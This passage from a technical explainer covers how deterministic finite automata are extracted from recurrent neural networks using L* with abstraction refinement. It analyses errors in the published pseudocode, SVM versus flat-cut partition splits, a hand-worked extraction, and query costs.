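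The procedure resembles the model-checking method of Clarke and colleagues, but that method checks a fixed property, so a spurious counterexample can only mean that the abstraction is too coarse. In an equivalence query, the hypothesis is also a guess about the network, so when it disagrees with the abstraction, either automaton may be wrong. Checking a disagreement is simpler than in the method of Clarke and colleagues, which needed symbolic techniques to analyse counterexamples. A network follows a single path for each word, so the teacher only has to run the network on the word.

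### Why the teacher prefers short counterexamples to refinements

A single conflict can justify both a counterexample and a refinement. For example, the hypothesis may be wrong about one word that leads to a cell, while other words that lead there prove that the cell is too coarse. Weiss and colleagues then return the counterexample and leave the partition unchanged.

Weiss and colleagues do this because the hypothesis is what the extraction will return. For some networks, the two automata take a long time to agree and grow to more than 30,000 states, so they limit the extraction's time or size and return the last hypothesis when the extraction reaches the limit. They found the abstract automaton less accurate than the hypothesis in many cases. They suspect that L* benefits from its many separating suffixes, whereas the exploration assigns a network state to a cell without looking ahead.

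Postponing a refinement does little harm. The teacher keeps its partition from one query to the next, so it can split the cell later if that cell causes a conflict with another hypothesis. Each cell also adds work to every later exploration, and Weiss and colleagues warned in 2018 that unnecessary refinements can make the search too slow to be practical.

When several words are available, the teacher checks them from shortest to longest and returns the first counterexample it finds. A shorter counterexample may still exist among words it did not consider. Weiss and colleagues found in experiments that long counterexamples often made the hypothesis much larger without helping it generalise, but they did not explain why. One possible reason is that trained networks tend to make more mistakes on long words, so a long counterexample may reflect an isolated error rather than a rule the network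 follows.

The length of a counterexample also affects how much computation learning takes, to a degree that depends on the version of L*. Rivest and Schapire's binary search needs few extra queries to analyse a long counterexample, but it may still give L* a long suffix, which the network must then process for every row of the table. Isberner and Steffen (2014) note in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* that this search can be tricky to implement and that some have disputed its correctness.

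### Errors in the printed pseudocode

Weiss and colleagues' 2022 pseudocode differs from their text in two places. An implementation that follows the pseudocode literally would lose some of the method's guarantees.

One difference is in the routine that resolves a partition conflict. It goes through the visitors of the cell, appends s to each one's path, and compares the network with the hypothesis on the resulting word. But the exploration calls this routine before recording the new network state as a visitor and does not pass the path w₂ to the routine, so it tests w₁s but never w₂s. If the hypothesis is wrong only about w₂s, the teacher refines the partition when it should return a counterexample.

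This can cause an endless loop. Suppose the target language is again the words over the letter a whose length is a multiple of three, and the network's hidden value moves from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. The network accepts at 0, and each value has its own cell. The first hypothesis of L* accepts only the empty word and moves to its rejecting state on every a. After aaa, the network is back in the cell of 0, which is associated with the accepting start state, but the hypothesis is in its rejecting state. The empty suffix separates these two states, so according to the text, the teacher should test the empty word and aaa. The network accepts aaa and the hypothesis rejects it, so aaa is a counterexample.

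The printed routine tests only the empty word, on which the network and the hypothesis agree. It then tries to separate the value 0 from the other values reached in its cell, but there are none. The partition stays the same, and the same conflict recurs on the next pass.

If the third a led to 0.1 instead of exactly 0, and 0.1 behaved just like 0, the printed routine would separate two equivalent states. The next pass would then find aaa as a classification conflict, but the refinement would have been unjustified. With a longer suffix, the next pass might not find w₂s, because the exploration might drop a network state along the way.

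Recording the new state before calling the routine would not fully solve the problem. The pseudocode stores only one path for each network state, so in the example aaa would replace the empty word as the path of 0. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that two words could lead to exactly the same vector, but consider this too unlikely to matter in practice. In 2018 they suggested storing a list of paths for each vector. Passing w₂ to the routine and testing w₂s there would also work.

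The pseudocode and the text also differ on cells that the exploration has reached but not yet expanded. The pseudocode checks for a partition conflict only if the cell is already expanded, so if a second path enters an unexpanded cell with a different hypothesis state, the new association overwrites the old one. According to the text, the cell should keep its first association, and any later visit with a different hypothesis state should cause a conflict.

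This happens with the network that accepts exactly the words beginning with b. Suppose the partition again cuts the range at 0.5, and L* has already found the correct hypothesis, which has a start state, a rejecting state for words beginning with a, and an accepting state for words beginning with b. The exploration first reaches the upper cell through a and associates it with the rejecting state. It then reaches the same cell through b and associates it with the accepting state instead. When the exploration takes 0.6 from the queue, the network rejects but the associated state accepts, so the teacher returns a as a counterexample.

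However, both the network and the hypothesis reject a, so the teacher has refuted a correct hypothesis with a false counterexample. L* learns nothing from a word that its hypothesis already classifies correctly, so it could propose the same hypothesis again and get the same answer. Under the procedure in the text, the arrival of b causes a partition conflict, the network agrees with the hypothesis on both a and b, and the teacher separates 0.6 from 0.9.

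If the old and new hypothesis states both accept or both reject, the overwriting causes no immediate error. But the exploration then pairs the representative's successors with the wrong hypothesis states, and it may later report a false counterexample or miss a real one. Checking whether a cell has an associated hypothesis state, rather than whether it has been expanded, prevents both problems.

The 2018 pseudocode of Weiss and colleagues has the same two errors and a third. When a transition causes a conflict, it passes the cell where the transition starts to the routine that resolves the conflict, although the conflict is in the cell where the transition ends. In the example with multiples of three, the routine would look for a suffix that separates the rejecting state from itself, and no such suffix exists. The 2022 version corrects this call.

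These errors alone do not cast doubt on the experiments, which ran on a separate program. tech-srl's *Lstar Extraction* (2018), the code repository for the 2018 paper, puts the search for counterexamples in its own module. The method never needs the network's weights, and the extraction code works with any network that provides three functions: one that classifies a word, one that returns the initial state with its verdict, and one that takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state with its verdict.

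### What the answers guarantee

If the teacher follows the procedure in the text, every counterexample it returns is genuine, so it never rejects a correct hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the method "yields no false negatives".

They also showed that concrete inputs to the network justify every state of the extracted automaton, which limits its size. L* separates two states only when the network's answers require it, so if the network's language is regular, the hypothesis never has more states than the minimal DFA for that language. An automaton from a fixed partition can be larger than this even after minimisation, because badly placed cells can introduce distinctions that the network does not make. The limit depends on the language the network learned rather than the one it was meant to learn, so if the network has learned many exceptions, the extracted automaton may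 need many states.

The teacher also bases every refinement on concrete words, splitting a cell only after the network has accepted s from one state in the cell and rejected s from another. This justifies splitting the cell but not the exact position of the new boundary, which may also separate equivalent states elsewhere in the cell. The justification is weakest for the first refinement, when a single conflict can produce up to 2^d cells, or 1,024 when d is 10.

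An acceptance guarantees only that the hypothesis and the abstract automaton accept the same words, and that the hypothesis agrees with the network on the 1 + k|Σ| words the final pass visited. With ten cells and three symbols, that is 31 words. The sample words that Weiss and colleagues add to their queries provide some further evidence that the hypothesis matches the network, but do not prove it.

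Both automata can be wrong about the same word, as the network that counts in threes shows. If the partition cuts the network's range at 0.5, the value 0 has one cell, and 1 and 2 share the other. When the hypothesis accepts only the empty word, the exploration visits the empty word, a and aa, and the network and the hypothesis classify all three the same way. The value 2 falls into the cell that 1 represents and is paired with the same hypothesis state, so the exploration drops it and accepts the hypothesis. It never visits aaa, which the network accepts and both automata reject.

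Further testing can sometimes expose such an error. The code repository *Extracting FSM From RNNs* includes a routine intended to show how coverage-based testing can refute a model returned by refinement-based extraction. In one of the repository's examples, such testing runs 200 six-symbol walks from each state of the hypothesis, so it can try words that exploring the cells would never reach.

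## Splitting a cell of the partition

When a partition conflict shows that a cell is too coarse, the teacher refines the partition p into p′, using the network state h that caused the conflict and the set H of network states previously mapped to that cell. The new partition must assign every possible state vector to a cell, although the teacher has only h and H to decide the split.

### Two requirements

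Weiss and colleagues set two requirements for p′:

1. For every h₁ in H, p′(h) ≠ p′(h₁).
2. For any two network states h₁ and h₂, if p(h₁) ≠ p(h₂), then p′(h₁) ≠ p′(h₂).

The first requirement resolves the conflict. The second prevents a refinement from merging cells that an earlier one separated. Without it, the refinements for two conflicts could keep undoing each other's splits.

Many partitions meet both requirements, and some are useless. If p′ put h in a tiny cell that contains almost nothing else, the next network state that behaves like h would probably fall into the old cell and cause another conflict. p′ could also cut the whole space into so many cells that the exploration would never finish. Weiss and colleagues therefore also want the split to generalise from h and H to unseen network states, and to add as few cells as possible.

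In practice, the method relaxes the first requirement and accepts a split that separates h from at least one member of H. This can require extra passes, but it cannot produce a false counterexample.

### The support-vector split

For every refinement after the first, Weiss and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) to separate h from H. An SVM is a classifier that places the boundary between two sets of labelled points as far from both as possible. They used a Gaussian (RBF) kernel so that the boundary could curve. They thought other kernels or classifiers might work as well but did not try any.

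The kernel measures how similar two vectors are:

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The kernel equals 1 when x and y are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant γ. Weiss and colleagues use γ = 1/n, where n is the number of coordinates in a network state, so the exponent is minus the average squared difference per coordinate. Two states that differ by 0.5 in every coordinate have a kernel value of exp(−0.25), about 0.78, whether n is 100 or 1,000.

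The kernel is also an inner product. There is a map φ into a space of higher, possibly infinite, dimension such that K(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). Every image φ(x) has length 1, and the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(y) is 2 − 2K(x, y). The SVM looks for a flat boundary between the images, which usually corresponds to a curved boundary between the network states themselves. It gives each vector x a score

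u(x) = w·φ(x) + b

and the boundary consists of the vectors with score 0. Training tries to give h a score of at least 1 and every member of H a score of at most −1. The distance between the planes u = 1 and u = −1 is 2/‖w‖. This distance is the margin, and training makes it as wide as possible by minimising ½‖w‖².

Training may also let a state miss its required score, at a price of C for each unit by which it falls short. Weiss and colleagues set C to 10,000 "to encourage perfect splits". The trained score has the form

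u(x) = α_h K(h, x) − Σ αᵢ K(hᵢ, x) + b

where the sum runs over the members hᵢ of H. Each weight α lies between 0 and C, and α_h equals the sum of the αᵢ.

If H has a single member, symmetry gives b = 0, and the boundary is a flat cut halfway between h and that member. With more members, the boundary usually closes around h, so the new cell is a bounded region. For example, if h and m other states are all equally far from one another, b is −(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is negative when m is at least 2. A vector far from all the training states has a score close to b, so it stays in the old cell.

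This is roughly the region Weiss and colleagues wanted, large enough to include other network states that behave like h but small enough to exclude h's neighbours that behave differently. However, the SVM has only one example on h's side, so the region's size depends mainly on where the members of H lie.

### The decision tree

Weiss and colleagues store the partition as a decision tree. Each internal node holds one split, and each leaf is a cell. To find the cell of a network state, the teacher starts at the root and follows the matching branch at each split until it reaches a leaf.

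A refinement replaces one leaf with a node that has two leaves, so each SVM split adds exactly one cell. The other leaves do not change, so network states in different leaves stay in different leaves. The tree therefore meets the second requirement however badly an SVM performs. The SVM only has to work within one leaf, because h and H always come from the same leaf.

The number of cells depends on the number of refinements, not on the length of the network state as in Omlin and Giles's quantisation. A longer state still makes each kernel value slower to compute.

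Looking up a cell can be slow if the tree is unbalanced. If every split divides a leaf created by the previous split, the tree is a chain, and a lookup may need one SVM evaluation per cell. Weiss and colleagues accept this because the number of cells grows slowly. They also describe the tree's storage as linear in the number of cells, which is true if each classifier counts as one unit. However, an SVM must store every training state with a nonzero weight, so a split against a large H can use more memory than a split against a single state.

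### The first split

If the first refinement only split the single starting cell in two, the abstract automaton would have at most two states, and the teacher might soon accept a hypothesis that is far too small. Weiss and colleagues therefore build the first split differently:

1. Compute the mean of H.
2. For each coordinate, measure the gap between h and this mean.
3. Choose the d coordinates with the largest gaps.
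4. Cut the whole space along each chosen coordinate, at the midpoint of its gap.

Suppose H contains (0.9, 0.1, −0.2) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.2), and h is (−0.6, 0.5, −0.1). The mean of H is (0.8, 0.2, −0.2), so the gaps between the mean and h are 1.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With d = 2, the split cuts the two coordinates with the largest gaps at the middle of each gap, the first at 0.1 and the second at 0.35, which makes four cells. Each cut separates h from both members of H. Quantisation with a cut at zero would have left all three states on the same side in the second coordinate.

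Weiss and colleagues (2018) describe the split as a tree of depth d in which every node on layer i cuts the coordinate with the i-th largest gap. All nodes on a layer make the same cut, so ten coordinates and ten thresholds are enough to describe a tree with d = 10, which has 1,024 leaves. The exploration may never reach many of these leaves. Weiss and colleagues recommend setting d to about 7 to 10, and raising it if the extraction seems to have stopped too early. The choice of d affects how much computation later queries take and how reliable they are.

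This split is based on little evidence. While there is only one cell, the exploration expands only the initial state h₀. If the hypothesis has two or more states, some symbol must lead from its start state to a different state, and the first such symbol causes a conflict. So h is always a state that the network reaches after a single symbol. H contains h₀ and at most a few other states, each also reached after one symbol, and it never has more members than the alphabet has symbols. The split chooses up to ten coordinates for the whole space by comparing only these states. It may therefore miss coordinates that begin to matter only later in a word, and the SVM splits then have to compensate for the missing coordinates.

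The first split can leave h together with some members of H. Suppose d = 1, h has the value −0.6 in the chosen coordinate, and three members of H have 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5. The mean of H is about 0.43 and the cut falls at about −0.08, so the third member stays on h's side. But if h differs from the mean, the split always separates h from at least one member of H, because the mean lies on the far side of the cut and so at least one member must lie there too.

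### When the support-vector split separates nothing

Weiss and colleagues make the same claim for the SVM, that it "will always separate at least one" member of H from h. No averaging argument supports the claim here, and their published settings do not guarantee it. The argument below is derived from those settings, not from an experiment.

Keerthi and Lin prove in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel* that a Gaussian kernel makes any two sets of distinct vectors separable, whatever the value of γ. An SVM with no limit on its weights, known as a hard-margin SVM, would therefore separate h from all of H. Keerthi and Lin also note that the limit C makes no difference once it is at least as large as the largest weight in the hard-margin solution, so an SVM with C set to 10,000 is guaranteed to separate h from H if no weight in that solution exceeds 10,000.

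When each side of the split has only one state, both weights have the same value a, and training minimises a²(1 − K) − 2a, where K is the kernel value of the pair. The minimum is at a = 1/(1 − K), which exceeds 10,000 when K is above 0.9999. This happens when the average squared difference per coordinate is below about 0.0001. A network state in a two-layer GRU of hidden size 50 has 100 coordinates, so the two states would have to be less than about 0.1 apart.

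Below that distance, both weights stop at 10,000 and the states miss their required scores, but the boundary can still separate them. All values of b in a range centered on 0 are then equally good. If the solver picks 0, the boundary is still the flat cut halfway between the states. The claim therefore holds for a single pair, up to the choice of b and rounding errors.

It can fail when H has several members. The weight of h equals the sum of the weights in H, so if α_h stops at C, the weights in H sum to C. If at least two of them are positive, each is below C. In the optimal solution, a state with a weight below C always meets its required score, so every member of H scores −1 or less and only h falls short. Shifting the boundary to correct h would reduce the penalty by C per unit for h but increase it by C per unit for each of the two or more members that score exactly −1.

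The score of h is then

u(h) = Cρ² − 1

where ρ is the distance from φ(h) to the nearest weighted average of the images of H. If ρ² is below 1/C, which is 0.0001 here, the score is negative and h ends up on the same side as all of H.

For example, h and the nine members of H could be ten states in 100 dimensions, each 0.05 from every other. The kernel value of each pair is then about 1 − 0.000025, and ρ² is 10/9 of 0.000025, or about 0.000028. The members of H score −1 and h scores about −0.72, so the SVM doesn't separate h from H. The boundary passes about 0.1 beyond h, and the new cell contains none of the ten states. A limit of 72,000 would have been high enough to allow the hard-margin solution, which separates h from all nine.

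The SVM can fail to separate h from H at larger distances if h lies between members of H. Suppose H has two members and h is exactly halfway between them, at distance r from each. For small r, ρ² is then about 3(γr²)², which is much smaller than for a pair of states at the same distance. In 100 dimensions, the SVM fails whenever r is less than about 0.76. At r = 0.5, h has a score of −0.81, the highest in the space, so the new cell is empty. In 100 dimensions, a state is unlikely to lie so exactly between two others unless the network's states lie along a line, as they might in a network that counts.

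By the same reasoning, partial splits should be rare. If α_h stays below C, the SVM finds the hard-margin solution and separates h from all of H. If α_h reaches C and several members of H share the weight, all of H lies on one side, and h may be on either side. Apart from ties in the choice of b and rounding errors, the SVM therefore separates h from every member of H or from none. The relaxed requirement allows partial splits, but it is not met when h is separated from none, and the same conflict can then recur in the next pass.

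Keerthi and Lin describe a similar effect. If C is fixed and the kernel is very wide compared with the distances between the points, the SVM assigns the whole space to the larger class. They assume that each class has at least two examples and set aside the case of a single example as abnormal, but in a refinement h is always the only example of its class.

None of this shows how often such failures occur. An average difference of 0.01 per coordinate is small for values between −1 and 1, and two states that close will usually behave alike. Exceptions are most likely in networks that amplify small differences over many symbols. Weiss and colleagues report that their method found counterexamples despite imperfect splits.

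### A flat cut instead of an SVM

A simpler split provides the guarantee that the SVM lacks. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, cut a cell with the flat surface halfway between two conflicting states h₁ and h₂, perpendicular to the line that joins them. A vector x belongs to one side or the other according to the sign of

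(h₂ − h₁)·(x − (h₁ + h₂)/2)

This value is ½‖h₂ − h₁‖² at h₂ and −½‖h₂ − h₁‖² at h₁, so the cut separates any two distinct states, however close. The cut needs no training and has no hyperparameters C or γ to choose. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also check that the two states are in different cells before they accept the split.

The same cut is used when a cell contains both accepted and rejected states, with h₁ as the conflicting state and h₂ as the mean of all the others in the cell. The averaging argument for the first split applies here too, so the cut separates h₁ from at least one of the other states. It may leave several of them on the same side as h₁, which then takes further cuts to fix. A hard-margin SVM would have separated h₁ from all of them at once.

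Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared SVM splits with flat cuts on 54 networks, an LSTM and a GRU for each of 27 small regular languages. The networks had one layer of 16 units, and each extraction had a ten-second limit. Extraction with SVMs was significantly slower, with p = 0.004 for the LSTMs and p = 0.046 for the GRUs. Many runs used the full ten seconds with either split, so the time of the last refinement or counterexample is more informative than the total time. The last refinement or counterexample came earlier with the flat cut on 23 of the 27 LSTMs and 20 of the 27 GRUs. With the flat cut, the extracted automaton agreed with the network on every test word for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs.

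These results come from much smaller networks than Weiss and colleagues used, and from a different equivalence query, which tests words in order of length instead of exploring cells. They suggest that the SVM's curved boundary is not essential for easy languages, but they do not show how well a flat cut would work on a network state with hundreds of coordinates.

For the LSTMs, Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tried a starting partition made by grouping the hidden states with k-means, using a standard heuristic to choose between two and five clusters. This reduced the number of later refinements, but the clustering took about as much time as it saved, and the total extraction time did not improve significantly (p = 0.97).

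## A complete extraction worked by hand

A network with a single hidden value is small enough that we can work through the extraction by hand, from the first hypothesis to the accepted automaton. The network below counts a's in threes, like the one in earlier examples, but it also reads a second letter, b, which doesn't change its state.

### The network

The initial state is h₀ = 0, the network accepts when h is below 0.5, and its transition function is

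g(h, a) = min(1 + 2h, 4.5 − 1.5h)

g(h, b) = h

From 0, the letter a leads to 1, the smaller of 1 and 4.5. From 1, both expressions give 3. From 3, they give 7 and 0, so the network returns to 0. The network is therefore always in state 0, 1 or 3, and it accepts exactly the words whose number of a's is divisible by three. The minimal DFA for this language has three states.

The function g(h, a) is continuous, rises to a peak of 3 at h = 1, and then falls. It equals 1 + 2h − 3.5·max(0, h − 1), so a single ReLU unit is enough to compute it. The teacher can evaluate g and f at any value of h, but it is not given the fact that only three values occur.

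The run follows the procedure that Weiss and colleagues describe in their text, not their printed pseudocode, and explores a before b. The teacher keeps every path to a network state, which matters here because b leaves h unchanged, so infinitely many words lead to exactly the same value of h.

### The first query

L* begins as it did when learning the words over the single letter a whose length is a multiple of three. After querying the empty word, a, b, aa and ab, it proposes a hypothesis with an accepting start state X and a rejecting state Y. The letter a leads from X to Y, b leads from X back to X, and both letters lead from Y back to Y. The hypothesis accepts the words that contain no a.

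The partition starts with one cell, and the first pass ends almost at once.

| Word | Network state | Cell | Hypothesis state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | only cell | X | both accept; expand the cell |
| a | 1 | only cell | Y | partition conflict with X |

X accepts and Y rejects, so the separating suffix is the empty word, and the two test words are the empty word and a. The network accepts the empty word and rejects a. The hypothesis does the same, so the teacher must refine the partition.

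The first refinement cuts up to d coordinates, but this network has only one, so there is one cut whatever the value of d. The cut falls at 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, and creates a low cell and a high cell. The exploration then starts again.

| Word | Network state | Cell | Hypothesis state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | low | X | both accept; expand low |
| a | 1 | high | Y | both reject; expand high |
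| b | 0 | low | X | both accept; drop |
| aa | 3 | high | Y | both reject; drop |
| ab | 1 | high | Y | both reject; drop |

The queue is empty and the exploration found no conflict, so it would accept the hypothesis, even though the network accepts aaa. As with the earlier network that counts in threes, the exploration dropped a state (here, 3) one step before the error would have appeared.

The five words in this pass are the same five that L* had already asked about. The hypothesis agrees with the answers to all five, so the pass could not have found a classification conflict.

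### A random word exposes the error

Weiss and colleagues try 100 random words before accepting a hypothesis, which can keep the extraction from ending with a wrong one. In their 2022 experiments on small regular languages, they drew each word's length uniformly from 0 to 10 and each letter uniformly from the alphabet.

The hypothesis is wrong about a word if the number of a's is divisible by three but not zero. In a word of at most ten letters, that means three, six or nine a's. The probability that one random word exposes the error is therefore

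(1/11) Σ [C(n,3) + C(n,6) + C(n,9)] / 2ⁿ ≈ 0.21

where n runs from 0 to 10 and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of n positions. On average the teacher needs about five words to find a counterexample, and the chance that all 100 miss is about one in 23 billion.

These odds depend heavily on the language. If a similar network counted in tens, the only random word that could refute the first hypothesis would be ten a's in a row, and a sample of 100 words would include it less than 1% of the time. If the network counted in elevens, no word of ten letters or fewer could refute the hypothesis.

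Weiss and colleagues also describe a safeguard that takes less computation, meant mainly to prevent the teacher from accepting an automaton with a single state. The teacher checks one accepted and one rejected word at every query, and they used the shortest words available. For this network those are the empty word and the word *a*. The hypothesis already classifies both correctly, so the safeguard would not help here.

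Trained networks can cause the same problem. In 2018 Weiss and colleagues reported that one of their LSTM extractions ended with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. They suggested a deeper initial split, but that cannot help when there is only one coordinate to split. In 2022 they trained a GRU on each of the seven Tomita languages, and for three of these networks the first counterexample came from the random words.

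In the toy run, the shortest counterexample is aaa, which appears in about 68% of batches of 100 words. The rest of the run uses this word, but any other counterexample would also lead to the correct automaton, because each counterexample makes L* add at least one state and L* never proposes an automaton with more than the three states of the minimal DFA.

### The second query

As in the single-letter example, the counterexample aaa makes L* add the suffix a, and aa becomes a third prefix. The new hypothesis has states X, Y and Z, of which only X accepts. The letter a leads from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X, and b leaves each state unchanged. This automaton is correct, but the teacher has not accepted it yet.

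The teacher kept the partition from the first query, so there are still only two cells.

| Word | Network state | Cell | Hypothesis state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | low | X | both accept; expand low |
| a | 1 | high | Y | both reject; expand high |
| b | 0 | low | X | still in the queue |
| aa | 3 | high | Z | partition conflict with Y |

A conflict was unavoidable because the hypothesis has three states and the partition has only two cells. Y and Z both reject, so the empty word does not separate them, but the letter a does. It leads from Y to Z, which rejects, and from Z to X, which accepts. The teacher therefore tests aa and aaa. The network rejects aa and accepts aaa, as the hypothesis does, so the teacher splits the high cell to separate 3 from 1.

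With one state on each side, the support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at 2. The flat cut of Wickramasinghe and colleagues would fall at the same point. The boundary splits the high cell into a middle cell, from 0.5 to 2, and a smaller high cell above 2.

| Word | Network state | Cell | Hypothesis state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | low | X | both accept; expand low |
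| a | 1 | middle | Y | both reject; expand middle |
| b | 0 | low | X | both accept; drop |
| aa | 3 | high | Z | both reject; expand high |
| ab | 1 | middle | Y | both reject; drop |
| aaa | 0 | low | X | both accept; drop |
| aab | 3 | high | Z | both reject; drop |

There are no conflicts, and the 100 random words cannot refute a correct hypothesis, so the teacher accepts it. Exploring b before a would have produced the same cuts and the same automaton.

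The accepted hypothesis is correct for every word, because each cell contains only one network state that can occur. The teacher's checks cannot establish this, however, because the final pass, like the one in the first query, visited only the prefixes in L*'s table and their one-letter extensions, all of which L* had already queried. The exploration produced the same kind of evidence for the wrong hypothesis as for the right one, and only the random words distinguished them.

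### The first query with the finer partition

The exploration could have refuted the first hypothesis without random words if the cut at 2 had already existed. The next table shows the first query repeated with three cells and the two-state hypothesis.

| Word | Network state | Cell | Hypothesis state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | low | X | both accept; expand low |
| a | 1 | middle | Y | both reject; expand middle |
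| b | 0 | low | X | both accept; drop |
| aa | 3 | high | Y | both reject; expand high |
| ab | 1 | middle | Y | still in the queue |
| aaa | 0 | low | Y | partition conflict with X |

The state 3 now has its own cell, so the exploration expands it and reaches 0 again, this time with the hypothesis in Y. The separating suffix is the empty word, and the teacher tests every recorded path to the low cell along with aaa. The network accepts the empty word, b and aaa. The hypothesis accepts the first two but rejects aaa, so the teacher returns it as a counterexample.

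The middle and high cells are both paired with Y without conflict. The extra cell is useful because it makes the exploration take one more step.

### Refinement depends on the hypothesis

The teacher did not make the cut at 2 during the first query because it refines the partition only when two words lead to the same cell but to different hypothesis states. The words a and aa both led the first hypothesis to Y, so the network states 1 and 3 could not conflict, even though reading another a has different results in the two states.

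Each error prevented the other from being corrected. The hypothesis would separate a from aa only after a counterexample, and the exploration could find one only if 1 and 3 were in different cells. This happened because the method refines the partition only when concrete words justify it, so refinement cannot directly correct the hypothesis when it misses a distinction.

A cut can still separate such states by accident. Suppose the network had a second coordinate with the values 0, 1 and 0 in its three states. With d = 2, the first refinement would compare (0, 0) with (1, 1) and cut both coordinates at 0.5. The state after aa, (3, 0), would then have its own cell, and the exploration would find aaa. The first refinement cuts several coordinates to make such accidental separations more likely.

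Wickramasinghe and colleagues split cells that contain both accepted and rejected states, regardless of the hypothesis. This rule would separate 0 from 1 but not 1 from 3, because the network rejects both. Their method would still find the error, because it tests words in order of length, and aaa is the eighth word over this alphabet.

The same weakness can return after the hypothesis has improved. Suppose the toy network started at 0.01 instead of 0. After one, two and three a's, its state would be 1.02, 2.97 and 0.045. Every three a's multiply the distance from 0 by 4.5, so the state is 0.2025 after six a's and about 0.91 after nine a's, which the network rejects.

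The extraction would run as before, with cuts at 0.515 and 1.995 instead of 0.5 and 2, and the exploration would accept the same three-state hypothesis. The states 0.01 and 0.045 share the low cell, and the hypothesis is in X after both the empty word and aaa, so no conflict triggers a refinement. But the hypothesis accepts the word of nine a's, which the network rejects.

Random words are much less likely to expose this error. Among words of at most ten letters, only those with exactly nine a's do so, and a batch of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing one. Weiss and colleagues also suggest drawing lengths from 0 to 100, which would make the error far easier to find because the network and the hypothesis also disagree on words with 11, 12, 15 or 16 a's.

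## How the coarseness of the partition affects a query

A finer partition makes an equivalence query slower but makes the teacher less likely to accept a wrong hypothesis. In the worked example, a third cell would have revealed the error in the first hypothesis and required one extra network step. On a trained network with a large alphabet, extra cells can add tens of thousands of steps to a query.

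### The cost of one pass

Let k be the number of cells that a pass reaches and m the number of symbols in the alphabet. The exploration applies g once per symbol in each cell it expands, so a pass takes km network steps if it finds no conflict and at most km if it stops at one.

After each step, the teacher looks up the new state's cell in the decision tree. If r SVM splits form a chain, one lookup may take all r SVM tests plus the d threshold tests of the first split, so the lookups in a pass take up to km(d + r) tests.

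In practice r can stay small. In 2022 Weiss and colleagues ran 200 extractions on 40 networks that had imperfectly learned ten-state automata over ten symbols. The final partition averaged between 1,029 and 1,035 cells, depending on the type of network and the time limit. The first split accounts for up to 1,024 of these, so the SVMs added only about 5 to 11 cells, even in runs of 1,000 seconds.

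Timings from 2018 fit the count of km steps. Weiss and colleagues ran fixed quantisation for 50 seconds on each network. On LSTMs of hidden size 100, it reached about 2,250 cells when the alphabet had three symbols and about 1,400 when it had five. Both figures correspond to roughly 7,000 network steps, or 140 per second. On LSTMs of hidden size 500, it completed only about 1,800 steps in 50 seconds, because each step takes longer in a larger network.

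The next table gives the number of steps in a pass that reaches every cell. Weiss and colleagues used an alphabet of three symbols for many of their random automata, 28 for balanced parentheses and 38 for email addresses.

| Cells | 3 symbols | 28 symbols | 38 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (d = 7) | 384 | 3,584 | 4,864 |
| 1,024 (d = 10) | 3,072 | 28,672 | 38,912 |
| 2^50 | 3.4 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 4.3 × 10^16 |

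In the 2022 experiments, quantisation ran at about 600 steps per second on the GRUs. At that speed, a pass over 1,024 cells takes about five seconds with an alphabet of three symbols and 65 seconds with 38. A pass over 2^50 cells with three symbols would take about 180,000 years. Even 2^50 is low for these networks, because a two-layer GRU of hidden size 50 has 100 coordinates, and splitting the range of each in half gives 2^100 cells.

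The time an exploration takes depends on the number of cells it reaches, which may be far smaller than the number in the partition. For GRUs of hidden size 100 with three symbols and five-state targets, a full extraction took 3.2 seconds on average. At 600 steps per second, that is enough time to expand about 650 cells across all passes of all queries, so the final pass of a typical run must have reached well under 1,024 cells.

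### Conflicts and restarts

The teacher runs extra words through the network to resolve a partition conflict. If the cell has v earlier visitors, the teacher tests up to v + 1 words, each ending with the separating suffix s. It has already computed the network states reached just before s, so if it continues from these stored states, it needs at most (v + 1)|s| more steps.

A complete pass puts km + 1 visitors into k cells, so a cell has about m visitors on average. The suffix has at most n − 2 symbols when the hypothesis has n states. With 28 symbols and a ten-state hypothesis, a conflict in an average cell therefore takes at most 29 × 8 = 232 steps. Some cells collect many more visitors, such as a cell for words that the network rejects no matter what follows them.

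Restarts can require far more computation. In the worst case, every refinement comes near the end of a pass, and a query with r refinements takes almost (r + 1)km steps. With 1,024 cells, 28 symbols and ten refinements, this is about 315,000 steps.

The implementation does not restart when the split moves only the new network state h and leaves every earlier network state in its old cell. An SVM split changes only one leaf of the tree, so the teacher can check this by reclassifying the earlier states in that leaf.

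If the new partition puts an earlier state on h's side, continuing the exploration could give a wrong result. The exploration may have dropped that state because its old cell already had a representative. Under the new partition, the state might be the first to reach its cell, and the exploration would have to expand it.

Weiss and colleagues found that their splits "very often" made a restart unnecessary. This agrees with the earlier calculation that an SVM should normally separate h from all the other visitors or from none. The first split, unlike later ones, cuts the whole space and may scatter the earlier visitors over several cells. Restarting at that point takes little work because the exploration has expanded only h₀ and would repeat at most m steps.

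### Early exits and a lasting partition

The teacher makes a complete pass only when it accepts. Accepting a hypothesis with n states takes at least nm steps, because the abstract automaton needs at least n cells. The teacher can reject a hypothesis after only a few steps.

The 200 extractions on imperfect networks show how much this can save. The teacher never accepted a hypothesis in these runs, so every query it completed ended with a counterexample. The average query took less than 1.5 seconds, or about 900 steps at the GRUs' speed. The final abstract automata had at least 157 states on average after minimisation, so a complete pass over their ten-symbol alphabet would have needed at least 1,570 steps. The average query therefore probably ended before the exploration could finish one such pass.

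Keeping the partition between queries also saves work. The teacher doesn't have to repeat the first split or train the same SVMs again, and it checks each new hypothesis against a partition that already reflects the earlier conflicts. But no operation merges cells. If a split separates equivalent network states, the extra cell stays in the tree, and any later pass that reaches it takes another m steps.

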